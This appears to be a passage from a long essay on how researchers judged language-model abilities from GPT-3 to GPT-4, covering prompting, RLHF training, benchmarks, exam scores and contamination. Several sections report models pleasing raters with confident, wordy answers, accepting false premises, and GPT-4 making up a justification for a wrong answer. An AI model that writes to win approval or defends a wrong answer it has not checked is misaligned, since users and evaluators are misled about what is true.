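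Some academics thought GPT-3 wasn't a proper object of study because they could not inspect it and had to pay OpenAI to use it. Critics called work on it "API science", and Bowman told Quanta Magazine that people frowned for a while on papers mainly about GPT-3. Anna Rogers dropped a plan for another benchmark because she thought checking whether GPT-3 could continue certain strings of characters was "product testing for free". These objections gave academics a reason not to find out how capable GPT-3 was, even though they had no bearing on its abilities.

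### How the prompt changes the answer

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a prompt that looks like a quiz will most likely get a quiz answer. The model is more likely to give a true answer only to the extent that true answers are more likely continuations of the prompt. A badly framed question can therefore get a bad answer from a model that would have done better with a different framing.

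In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access to GPT-3, tested it with OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which contained five factual questions, each answered correctly in a full sentence. He then added his own questions. GPT-3 did well on questions about animals and presidents, but it also answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and when Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

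In the five examples, every question makes sense and gets a confident reply, so the most likely next line is another confident reply rather than an objection that the question is silly. Lacker himself pointed out that his prompt had no examples of nonsense and that a different prompt could drastically change GPT-3's behaviour.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples. GPT-3 then began to flag nonsense. The blog post *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that when asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of 35.9% as the first word and "A" 17.5%. When the tester typed "A" by hand, GPT-3 wrote that a quoit has two bonks. GPT-3 could give either answer, and the introduction made the sensible one more likely.

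The same post reports a longer test with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The second score is a little generous. GPT-3 rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples beginning with "how" were nonsense, and the tester fixed the prompt and then counted the question as a success. The total also leaves out eight sensible questions written to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?"

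The argument resumed in June 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published nonsense questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* responded with a similar prompting technique. Davis (2022) suspected that the prompt led GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He allowed a third reply, "I don't know", and asked odd but meaningful questions. GPT-3 labeled as nonsense a question about whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand. It correctly answered that Buffalo would see a solar eclipse on 8 April 2024, but gave the same answer for 7 April. Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance but not reliable, and acknowledged that his sample was very small.

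*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* argues that a tester can prove GPT-3 knows how to do something but can't prove that it doesn't, because another prompt might work. Marcus and Davis had already answered a version of this argument. They got GPT-3 to judge the grape juice safe by rewriting the story as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, which it could have gotten right half the time by guessing. They objected that nobody knows in advance which wording will give the right answer.

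A prompt that works only after someone has spotted GPT-3's mistake is no use to people who want to rely on the model. This matters less to forecasters, who want to know what a better method or a later model might achieve. For them, a success on a new question is informative even if GPT-3 fails the next one.

Scepticism also shaped how people saw the improvements as OpenAI kept updating its models. In 2022, one critic went back to questions GPT-3 had got wrong that January and suspected human help. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) points to the roughly 40 contractors who labelled training examples for InstructGPT, and concludes that OpenAI was using them to clean up GPT-3's answers by hand. The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI did train on customers' requests, but anyone who believed it could attribute every improvement to the contractors.

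### One added sentence

In May 2022, a few weeks before AI Impacts began its survey, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) at the University of Tokyo and Google showed how much a prompt could matter. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they added "Let's think step by step" after a question, where the answer should start, and let the model write. They then fed all of its text back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the answer it gave.

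Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Other additions to the prompt gave different scores on MultiArith, so the wording mattered.

| Text added after the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
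| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

The prompt "Let's think step by step" probably helps because it makes a worked solution the natural continuation. A model that has to give a number at once must work it out in one go. If it writes out the steps first, it can build on each result, because the result becomes part of the text it continues from. Ordinary few-shot prompting, with eight examples that gave only the answers, had raised the MultiArith score to just 33.8%.

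These scores come from an InstructGPT model, so some of the gain could depend on its extra training. But Kojima and colleagues also found large gains in the original GPT-3 and in PaLM. PaLM's score on GSM8K varied widely with the method, although its parameters stayed the same. It scored 12.5% when given only the question, 17.9% with ordinary examples and 43.0% with the added sentence. It reached 74.4% when researchers gave it worked examples and took the most common answer from many attempts.

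The method didn't improve scores on common-sense questions, and it did little for small models. Sometimes the model reached the right answer, kept writing and changed it to a wrong one. Even with the sentence, InstructGPT failed most of the GSM8K problems.

A researcher who asked such a model plain questions in early 2022 and recorded 10% would have measured about a quarter of the accuracy it could reach with five extra words in the prompt. Two researchers had used a similar sentence on GPT-3 in 2021, but only on a simple arithmetic problem, and they did not measure its effect across tasks. So for two years, anyone with access to the largest models could have had them work through problems in steps, but hardly anyone knew how. This is probably the best excuse for researchers who looked at GPT-3 in 2020 and were unimpressed.

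### Outdated failures

Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that NLP researchers had reacted to hype by describing existing systems as weaker than they were.

His main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who used a simple program to add text to a reading test that fooled computers but not people. The best system they examined scored 39 out of 100 on one altered set, while a 2019 model scored 69. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 study to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

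Bowman then looked at how old the models in new research were. He picked ten papers analysing models like BERT at random from the 2021 meeting of NAACL, a large NLP conference. None of the models had come out after the summer of 2019, and five papers covered only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, compared with two at another conference later that year. The age of a model could matter a great deal. On one common-sense test, BERT does slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could run in almost the same way, gets 96%.

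Bowman made a related complaint that other researchers cited a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller as though it predicted how well a model would do on tasks that take place entirely in text. The paper held that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepted this if "meaning" is the link between words and the world outside language, but on that definition a program could translate perfectly without grasping meaning.

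Bowman warned that underclaiming could backfire even on well-meaning critics. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist it understands nothing, and may ignore their warnings about real harms such as bias.

There are several objections to his argument. He admitted that he knew of no results from the newest models on the 2017 test, so he was inferring from 2019 models that the old failures had mostly gone. Ten papers is a small sample. Researchers also had practical reasons to study older models, since good analysis is slow, as he acknowledged, and BERT was free to download when GPT-3 was behind a waiting list. Careless citations don't show what their writers privately believed, and he agreed that exaggeration was a problem too. Still, his count of models doesn't depend on anyone's motives. With a gap of two to three years, an academic who relied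 on the field's own analyses would have got a detailed picture of GPT-3 only in 2022 or 2023.

### People who did revise

Some people did change their minds at GPT-3, mostly because of its improvement over earlier models and the range of things a single model could do. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-3's common-sense knowledge was about two-thirds good, up from near zero for GPT-2, though she also called it "still broken". Nazneen Rajani, who now runs an AI company, found that GPT-3 would say women should not be allowed to vote, but thought it "mind-boggling" that she could teach it a completely new task in three or four lines of ordinary language. Both noticed the same sort of faults as the critics but gave them less weight.

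*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report of a discussion about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from greater size and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3's size. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann wrote that parts of the wider technology community both hoped and feared that GPT-3 might bring general AI a step closer.

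One participant in a later online discussion recalled ignoring this type of model until GPT-3, believing that general AI would come from a different approach. They changed their mind because GPT-3 could learn a pattern from a single example and write half-competent computer code, even though one wrong character can break a program. Many people had thought both abilities were impossible or far off. The account is anonymous and from memory, but it is unusually specific about which observations mattered and why. Anyone who believed that only a very different kind of machine could do these things should have changed their forecast a great deal after seeing GPT-3 do them.

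People building large models in company labs had been confident in scaling for longer, but according to Bowman, academic NLP researchers saw them as outsiders, and the two groups seldom talked. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, gave Quanta Magazine a reason to distrust a strong first impression of GPT-3: people have long read understanding into programs that produce language, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot.

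Being impressed by GPT-3 was not enough to change a researcher's forecast, either. Dugan had been showing it off on his laptop, but when he read a survey of the field's opinions at his first big conference in 2022, he thought some of the people in it sounded "like nutcases". Until ChatGPT came out, he dismissed the camp that believed scaling would lead to general intelligence.

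## What instruction tuning and the chat format changed

OpenAI built ChatGPT with methods it had published nine months earlier. Those methods gave ChatGPT some abilities that GPT-3 lacked, but most of the new ability seems to have come from a new base model that developers had been using for months before ChatGPT. ChatGPT also showed researchers some things that GPT-3 could already do. Those who changed their minds in 2023 were therefore reacting partly to a better model and partly to abilities they could have recognized up to two years sooner.

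### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes three steps. OpenAI's contractors, who had passed a screening test, did the human part of the work.

First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Some of the requests came from customers, but the contractors had to invent the earliest ones because people seldom gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions.

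Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs to learn from, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a separate "reward model", which gives any answer a single score, r. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

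Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high chances to the choices the contractors made. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the choices of the others 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

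Third, the model from the first step practised on about 31,000 more requests with no person involved. It wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tried to increase was

R = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x, π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability the model from the first step gave it, and β is a fixed weight. The second part takes points away when the model drifts far from where it started. Without it, the model could settle on strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

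The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered much of the lost performance by mixing in some ordinary next-word training.

### How often people preferred its answers

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. Part of that lead came from how OpenAI had prompted GPT-3. Two OpenAI researchers competed, spending an hour each, to find an opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. When GPT-3 was given the winning text, InstructGPT's share fell to 71%. Expert prompting therefore closed part of the gap, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT, which needed no such work from the user.

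People also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion GPT-3. This shows how much people care about getting an answer to the question they asked, not that the small model could do more. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a test in which models were told to remove offensive words from a sentence, and there size mattered a great deal and tuning hardly at all. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, which is about the same given the margin of error. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time.

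The preference figures come from contractors who followed OpenAI's instructions, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. OpenAI checked for two sources of bias. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences as those who had, and the results barely changed on requests that customers had written for GPT-3 rather than for InstructGPT.

### One request in three settings

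OpenAI asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story requests, including one about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. This is a reasonable continuation, since a line asking for a story may well come from a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story, in which a lost and exhausted frog jumps into a time machine.

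Someone who saw only GPT-3's reply would learn almost nothing about whether it could write a story in French. According to OpenAI, GPT-3 could do tasks of this kind but needed more careful prompting. (The researchers chose requests that would illustrate the difference, though they did not pick among the answers.)

If the user then types "let her meet Socrates", it is unclear from that line alone that "her" means the frog. A chat program gives the model the conversation so far, so the model continues from the original request, the story and the correction. To prepare ChatGPT for this, OpenAI had trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. It mixed these with the older InstructGPT data, converted to the same format.

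Conversation partly addresses Marcus and Davis's complaint about wording, because a user can start with poor wording and fix it. But the wording of a question could still hide some of ChatGPT's abilities. OpenAI warned that the model might claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

In another of OpenAI's examples, GPT-3 showed an ability only some of the time. The researchers gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT a short computer program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam, though it answered the question in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT explained the list in two sentences, but not quite correctly.

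### Comparing the models task by task

OpenAI said in January 2022 that instruction tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It argued that tuning could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. The InstructGPT paper reports that tuning took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. This makes OpenAI's claim plausible but doesn't prove it, because a small amount of well-chosen training might still teach a general skill.

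Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the claim more directly in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, running six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine language tasks. The table shows how the models are related and how they scored on one dataset, where the task is to judge whether a laptop review is positive or negative about a particular feature.

| Model | Built from | Further training | Correct, no examples | Correct, three examples |
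|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | (the original GPT-3) | none | – | – |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | imitation of good answers | 85% | 83% |
| code-davinci-002 | a descendant of GPT-3, trained on text and code | none | 93% | 97% |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | imitation of good answers | 86% | 85% |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF | 84% | 86% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT's model) | text-davinci-003 | tuning for chat | 86% | 91% |

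The best score came from code-davinci-002, which had no instruction tuning. Scores varied by task, but the general pattern was similar. The model with RLHF did about as well as its predecessor on most tasks and worse on some. ChatGPT's model was roughly level with text-davinci-003 but weaker at reading comprehension and labelling parts of speech.

The team also rewrote the reviews to reverse the opinion of the feature in question. The score of ChatGPT's model fell from 86% to 50%, and that of text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had tuned from the original GPT-3, fell from 85% to 54%. A researcher who cared most about this kind of reliability had no reason to be more impressed in 2023 than before.

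A smaller experiment shows how easily a user could miss what the original GPT-3 could do. Ye and colleagues gave davinci prompts that ended with the word "Answer", and it did well on several tasks without any examples. Without that word, its replies on most datasets were mostly unusable. Adding three examples to the prompt also helped with tasks whose answers need an unusual format, such as labelling every word in a sentence. But examples made little difference on tasks that need inference, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, so better prompting with examples did not remove all of GPT-3's limits.

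### What else changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The comparison has a serious flaw because OpenAI changed the base model as well as the tuning. It trained code-davinci-002 on ordinary text and billions of lines of public code. OpenAI described GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 (AIwire, 2022). It did not document how the training of the two series differed, so outsiders could not tell whether an improvement came from the code, newer text or something else.

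Comparing text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 in the table helps to separate these effects, because OpenAI tuned them by the same method but started from different base models. If tuning only revealed what a base model could do, the model built on the better base should score higher, and text-davinci-002 did on most tasks. Text-davinci-001 was the weakest of the tuned models overall, though it was competitive at reading comprehension and at judging the tone of reviews. This is fairly good evidence that the newer base model was more capable than GPT-3. Test scores changed very little from text-davinci-002 to ChatGPT.

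This evidence has some weaknesses too. Ye and colleagues tested the two base models on only 100 items per dataset, so chance alone could move a score of 93% by about five points either way. They tested text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000 items, which makes that comparison more reliable, but OpenAI may have tuned those two models on different data.

Researchers can also no longer repeat the study on OpenAI's service. OpenAI replaced the original GPT-3 base models with *davinci-002*, which also had no instruction tuning. OpenAI's *All models* page now lists that model as shut down.

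Even close observers had trouble following the changes at the time. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes months of conversations with dozens of people about odd behaviour in text-davinci-002 "due to RLHF". Nobody pointed out that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. It had trained the model to imitate demonstrations and the answers that raters had given full marks, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT models that became the API's default in January 2022 also differed from those in the research paper. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its announcement that they used "a similar but slightly different training method".

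Text-davinci-003 was the first large model in the table to get full RLHF. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported on it and ChatGPT together, so most outsiders first saw the result of full RLHF on a large model around the time ChatGPT came out. Full RLHF probably made the answers more pleasant to read, but Ye and colleagues' results suggest it did not make them correct more often.

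### What its builders and Yann LeCun said

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, and none of them claimed a breakthrough. Liam Fedus said the team had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of earlier models, but that it was easier to use and better at working out what people meant. Jan Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

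Fedus also said that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model, which is true of only some of the models OpenAI called InstructGPT. Text-davinci-002 shared ChatGPT's base, but the InstructGPT in the research paper came from GPT-3. Because the builders were comparing ChatGPT with models from 2022, their statements support the view that it was close to text-davinci-002 but don't show that it was close to the GPT-3 of 2020.

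These statements are more believable because people usually have a reason to exaggerate what is new about their product. But ChatGPT's builders also had some reason to play it down. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the team had not thought of ChatGPT as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already publicly available. That argument for releasing ChatGPT would have been weaker if it had been much more capable than its predecessors. Ye and colleagues, who had no such interest, reached much the same view of ChatGPT's test scores.

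Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, made a similar judgment in January 2023. According to *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, he told a small online gathering that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative, but that "it's well put together."

Yann LeCun's claim that ChatGPT was not particularly innovative is hard to dispute as a statement about techniques. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT not particularly innovative* points out that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI had used human feedback before ChatGPT. LeCun also said that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models. Popular Science thought he had a point but asked where those tools were. Meta had taken its own language model Galactica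 offline after three days, according to Khaleej Times. LeCun worked for a competitor, and outsiders could not check how good the unreleased models were.

### Whether old techniques can give new evidence

LeCun was judging how much ChatGPT added to the science of building language models, whereas researchers making forecasts want to know what such models can do. A familiar method can still produce a surprising result, so they could agree with LeCun and still have good reason to change their forecasts.

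How much ChatGPT should have changed a researcher's view depends on what she had already seen. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that language models can solve new problems in general, rather than only recombine familiar text. If a company then publishes an impressive example, her estimate should stay close to 20%, because companies choose their best examples and she would expect to see one either way.

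Then she gets access to a chatbot and writes three questions of her own. Suppose a model with the general ability would answer each correctly 70% of the time, and a model without it 35% of the time. Each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds that the model has the ability. Three correct answers raise the odds from 1:4 to 8:4, or from 20% to 67%. If the model gets one of the three wrong, her estimate rises only to about 32%. These numbers are invented, and real questions are rarely independent, but they show why testing a model can be much more informative than reading about it.

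By this reasoning, ChatGPT gave strong new evidence to people who had only read about language models, though most of that evidence was already known in the field. People who had spent 2022 testing text-davinci-002 learned little from it, since they had already asked that model their questions. LeCun said that labs such as his had very similar models, so he may have learned little from it too.

RLHF also makes impressive answers weaker evidence of a model's ability. It trains the model to write answers that people rate highly, so people would be impressed even if the underlying ability had not changed. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote that eating socks lets you taste the essence of enlightenment. InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, then added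 that there was no hard scientific evidence. Both models accepted the false premise, but InstructGPT's answer sounds much more knowledgeable.

ChatGPT had the same problem. OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and that it was wordy partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Bender and colleagues' warning that readers supply the meaning in fluent text applies more strongly to a model trained to please its readers. Researchers who changed their forecasts because ChatGPT wrote well may have changed them too much, while those who checked its answers to hard questions had better evidence.

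### Why the earlier models drew little notice

Developers could already use the InstructGPT models in early 2022. If seeing the ability were enough to change researchers' minds, their views should have started to shift then, but the AI Impacts survey that summer found almost no change in forecasts. One could conclude that ChatGPT changed people's views through the attention it attracted, and that evidence had little to do with it.

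Researchers could have tried the models, but OpenAI had done little to suggest that they offered anything new. According to AIwire, the company had not announced GPT-3.5 before it released ChatGPT, so the first outsiders to use text-davinci-002 had no official word that it belonged to a new series. OpenAI had presented InstructGPT mainly as a way to make models safer and more helpful, and said it scored about the same as GPT-3 on academic tests.

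Those academic tests were a poor guide to what had improved. In a sample of requests from OpenAI's customers, about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or answers to questions, the kind of task that fills academic test sets. OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic tasks, FLAN and T0, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. An NLP researcher who judged InstructGPT by the usual benchmarks would have seen no improvement or a slight decline, while the people using it saw a large improvement.

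Chat was also a bigger change for users than for the benchmarks. Only 8.4% of the requests in OpenAI's sample were for chat. Fedus told Heaven that adding conversations to the training data had "a big positive impact" on ChatGPT, so it differed from the earlier models in more than its interface. The lack of interest in text-davinci-003 is weak evidence either way, because it had hardly any time to attract notice before ChatGPT came out.

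OpenAI's staff were so used to the models that they misjudged how other people would react. Agarwal told Heaven that they worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. Willison (2023) quotes an account of an employee betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the number passed a million within five days.

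## What GPT-4 and the pace of releases added

ChatGPT scored about as well on tests as models that developers had been using for months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released fifteen weeks later, scored much higher. Researchers could also compare GPT-4 with several earlier models to judge how fast language models were improving.

### The same tests from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is the most useful test for this comparison, because developers reported scores on it from GPT-3 onwards. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. People hired online, with no special knowledge, scored 34.5%. The team estimated expert accuracy at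 about 89.8%, using strong candidates' scores in real exams and educated guesses for subjects without such scores.

GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while three smaller versions did no better than guessing. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It could state the order of operations in arithmetic but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

| Model | Announced | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
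| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 43.9% |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 67.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT's series) | November 2022 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% |

The Gopher score comes from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the Chinchilla score from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 scored 42.5 points more than GPT-3. Chinchilla had already gained 23.7 of those points by March 2022, so more than half of the improvement was public before AI Impacts began its survey that June. GPT-4 was still a large improvement over GPT-3.5, with less than half the error rate (13.6% compared with 30%).

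OpenAI reports an MMLU score of 70.7% for U-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further, and compares GPT-4 with PaLM itself on four other tests.

| Test | PaLM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 85.2% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 85.1% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Reading passages and doing sums with them (score out of 100) | 70.8 | 64.1 | 80.9 |
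| Writing short computer programs | 26.2% | 48.1% | 67.0% |

GPT-3.5 beat PaLM on only one of the four tests, writing programs. GPT-4 beat PaLM on all four, though not by much on the pronoun test. The conditions varied a little. On the reading test, for instance, PaLM's prompt had one worked example and the OpenAI models' prompts had three.

GPT-4 also scored 92% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5, but this gap is harder to interpret because OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's training text and had the model write out its steps. PaLM had already reached 74.4% in 2022 with its best-performing method.

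### Exams for people

GPT-4's exam results probably did more for its reputation than its MMLU score. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213. It put these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, GPT-4 was at about the 80th percentile and GPT-3.5 at the 25th. On a school calculus exam with a top grade of 5, GPT-4 got a 4 and GPT-3.5 a 1.

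Some people who had tested the earlier model closely expected some of this. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave text-davinci-003 the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. It got 50.3% right, which was enough to pass in only two subjects, evidence and torts. They predicted that a language model would soon pass the whole multiple-choice part, and GPT-4 did so about three months later.

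*GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) reports a similar jump on a test that OpenAI did not run, the 2021 training exam for plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 got 51% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 78%, which would have put them at the 3rd and 97th percentiles of the 1,255 trainee surgeons who took the exam.

Percentiles make such gains look bigger than they are. The trainees' scores were so close together that 27 more points moved the model past nearly all of them. A model that improves steadily will seem to improve suddenly as it passes through the range where most people score.

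GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on GRE writing or on two school English exams. It did worse on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, scoring 30 points out of 150 compared with GPT-3.5's 36.

### Questions seen in training

An exam score is less impressive if the model has already seen the questions. OpenAI checked for this by searching GPT-4's training text for three random 50-character stretches of each question. It found 39% of the questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for law schools, but GPT-4 would have scored higher on the other 61% alone, 169 instead of 163. On most exams, leaving out the questions the model had seen made little difference.

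AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* criticises this method because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. The post's best evidence comes from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. In the post's own tests on easy problems from 2021, GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Its training text ended that month. Given only a problem's title, it could produce a link to the contest the problem came from.

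This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised old programming problems. It doesn't undermine OpenAI's own Codeforces result, which used recent problems and put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile. The post also says the bar exam questions were probably new to GPT-4. Memorisation doesn't easily explain GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 either, because the training text for both ended at about the same time, though GPT-4 could still have remembered more of it.

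The post also objects more broadly that exams mostly test subject knowledge, which language models are good at. Even if GPT-4 had never seen a particular question, it had seen many like it, so it could get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. This is a good argument against concluding that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job, but a weaker one against the claim that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5, since both models had the same advantage.

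### The bar exam percentile

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's report gave no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the test mentioned a chart from a recent sitting, and Martínez found that GPT-4's score was close to the 90th percentile on a chart for a February exam in Illinois. People who take the exam in February tend to score lower than those who take it in July, because most of them have already failed it in July.

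He put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of first-time test takers. Among those who passed, he put it in the middle overall (48th percentile in his abstract, 45th in his table) but only at the 15th percentile on the essays. He reproduced the original team's multiple-choice score but doubted their essay score because of how they had graded the essays.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected his conclusion. Either way, GPT-4 passed. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that it scored 297, while even Arizona, which has a high pass mark, requires only 273. GPT-3.5 was 60 points short of that mark. So the change from failing to passing was a sound reason for a researcher to revise her forecast, but the claim that GPT-4 beat nine out of ten candidates was probably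 inflated.

These tests are less useful now. MMLU has had little room to show progress since 2023, because GPT-4 was already within four points of the test's estimated expert level. Exam results also remain hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of AI attempting a Polish legal qualifying exam, warns that people can easily overstate claims that a model "passes" unless testers report their methods in detail. It also concludes that human examiners still need to grade legal reasoning.

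### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft had an early version of GPT-4 months before its release. They wrote their own questions to try to avoid testing it on ones it had seen in training. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the paper they published in March 2023, argued that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI.

In an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck gave two reasons for setting standard tests aside. He did not know what text OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, and it might have included any published test. Tests for people are also designed for candidates who remember previous days, but GPT-4 kept no memory between sessions. His team therefore gave it tasks that were unlikely to be on the web, and often asked follow-up questions.

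In the best-known example, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language scientists use for diagrams. GPT-4 wrote code for an abstract unicorn with a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had put such a drawing online, and said further experiments confirmed this. The team then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to make the drawing a unicorn again, which it did, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. The team also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top.

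Bubeck also described failures. The team gave GPT-4 the sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asked it to change one digit so that the result changed in a particular way. GPT-4 picked a digit without trying the alternatives, got it wrong and then generated a justification for the wrong answer. Bubeck attributed this to its writing one word at a time without planning ahead.

Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that the paper was an example of a company turning a research paper into a PR pitch. He pointed out that the team called its own approach subjective and informal. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, said it was not clear that anything like human reasoning had produced GPT-4's text. Outsiders could not check the results because the team had tested a version of GPT-4 without the later safety training, and Microsoft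 said the public version was less powerful. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

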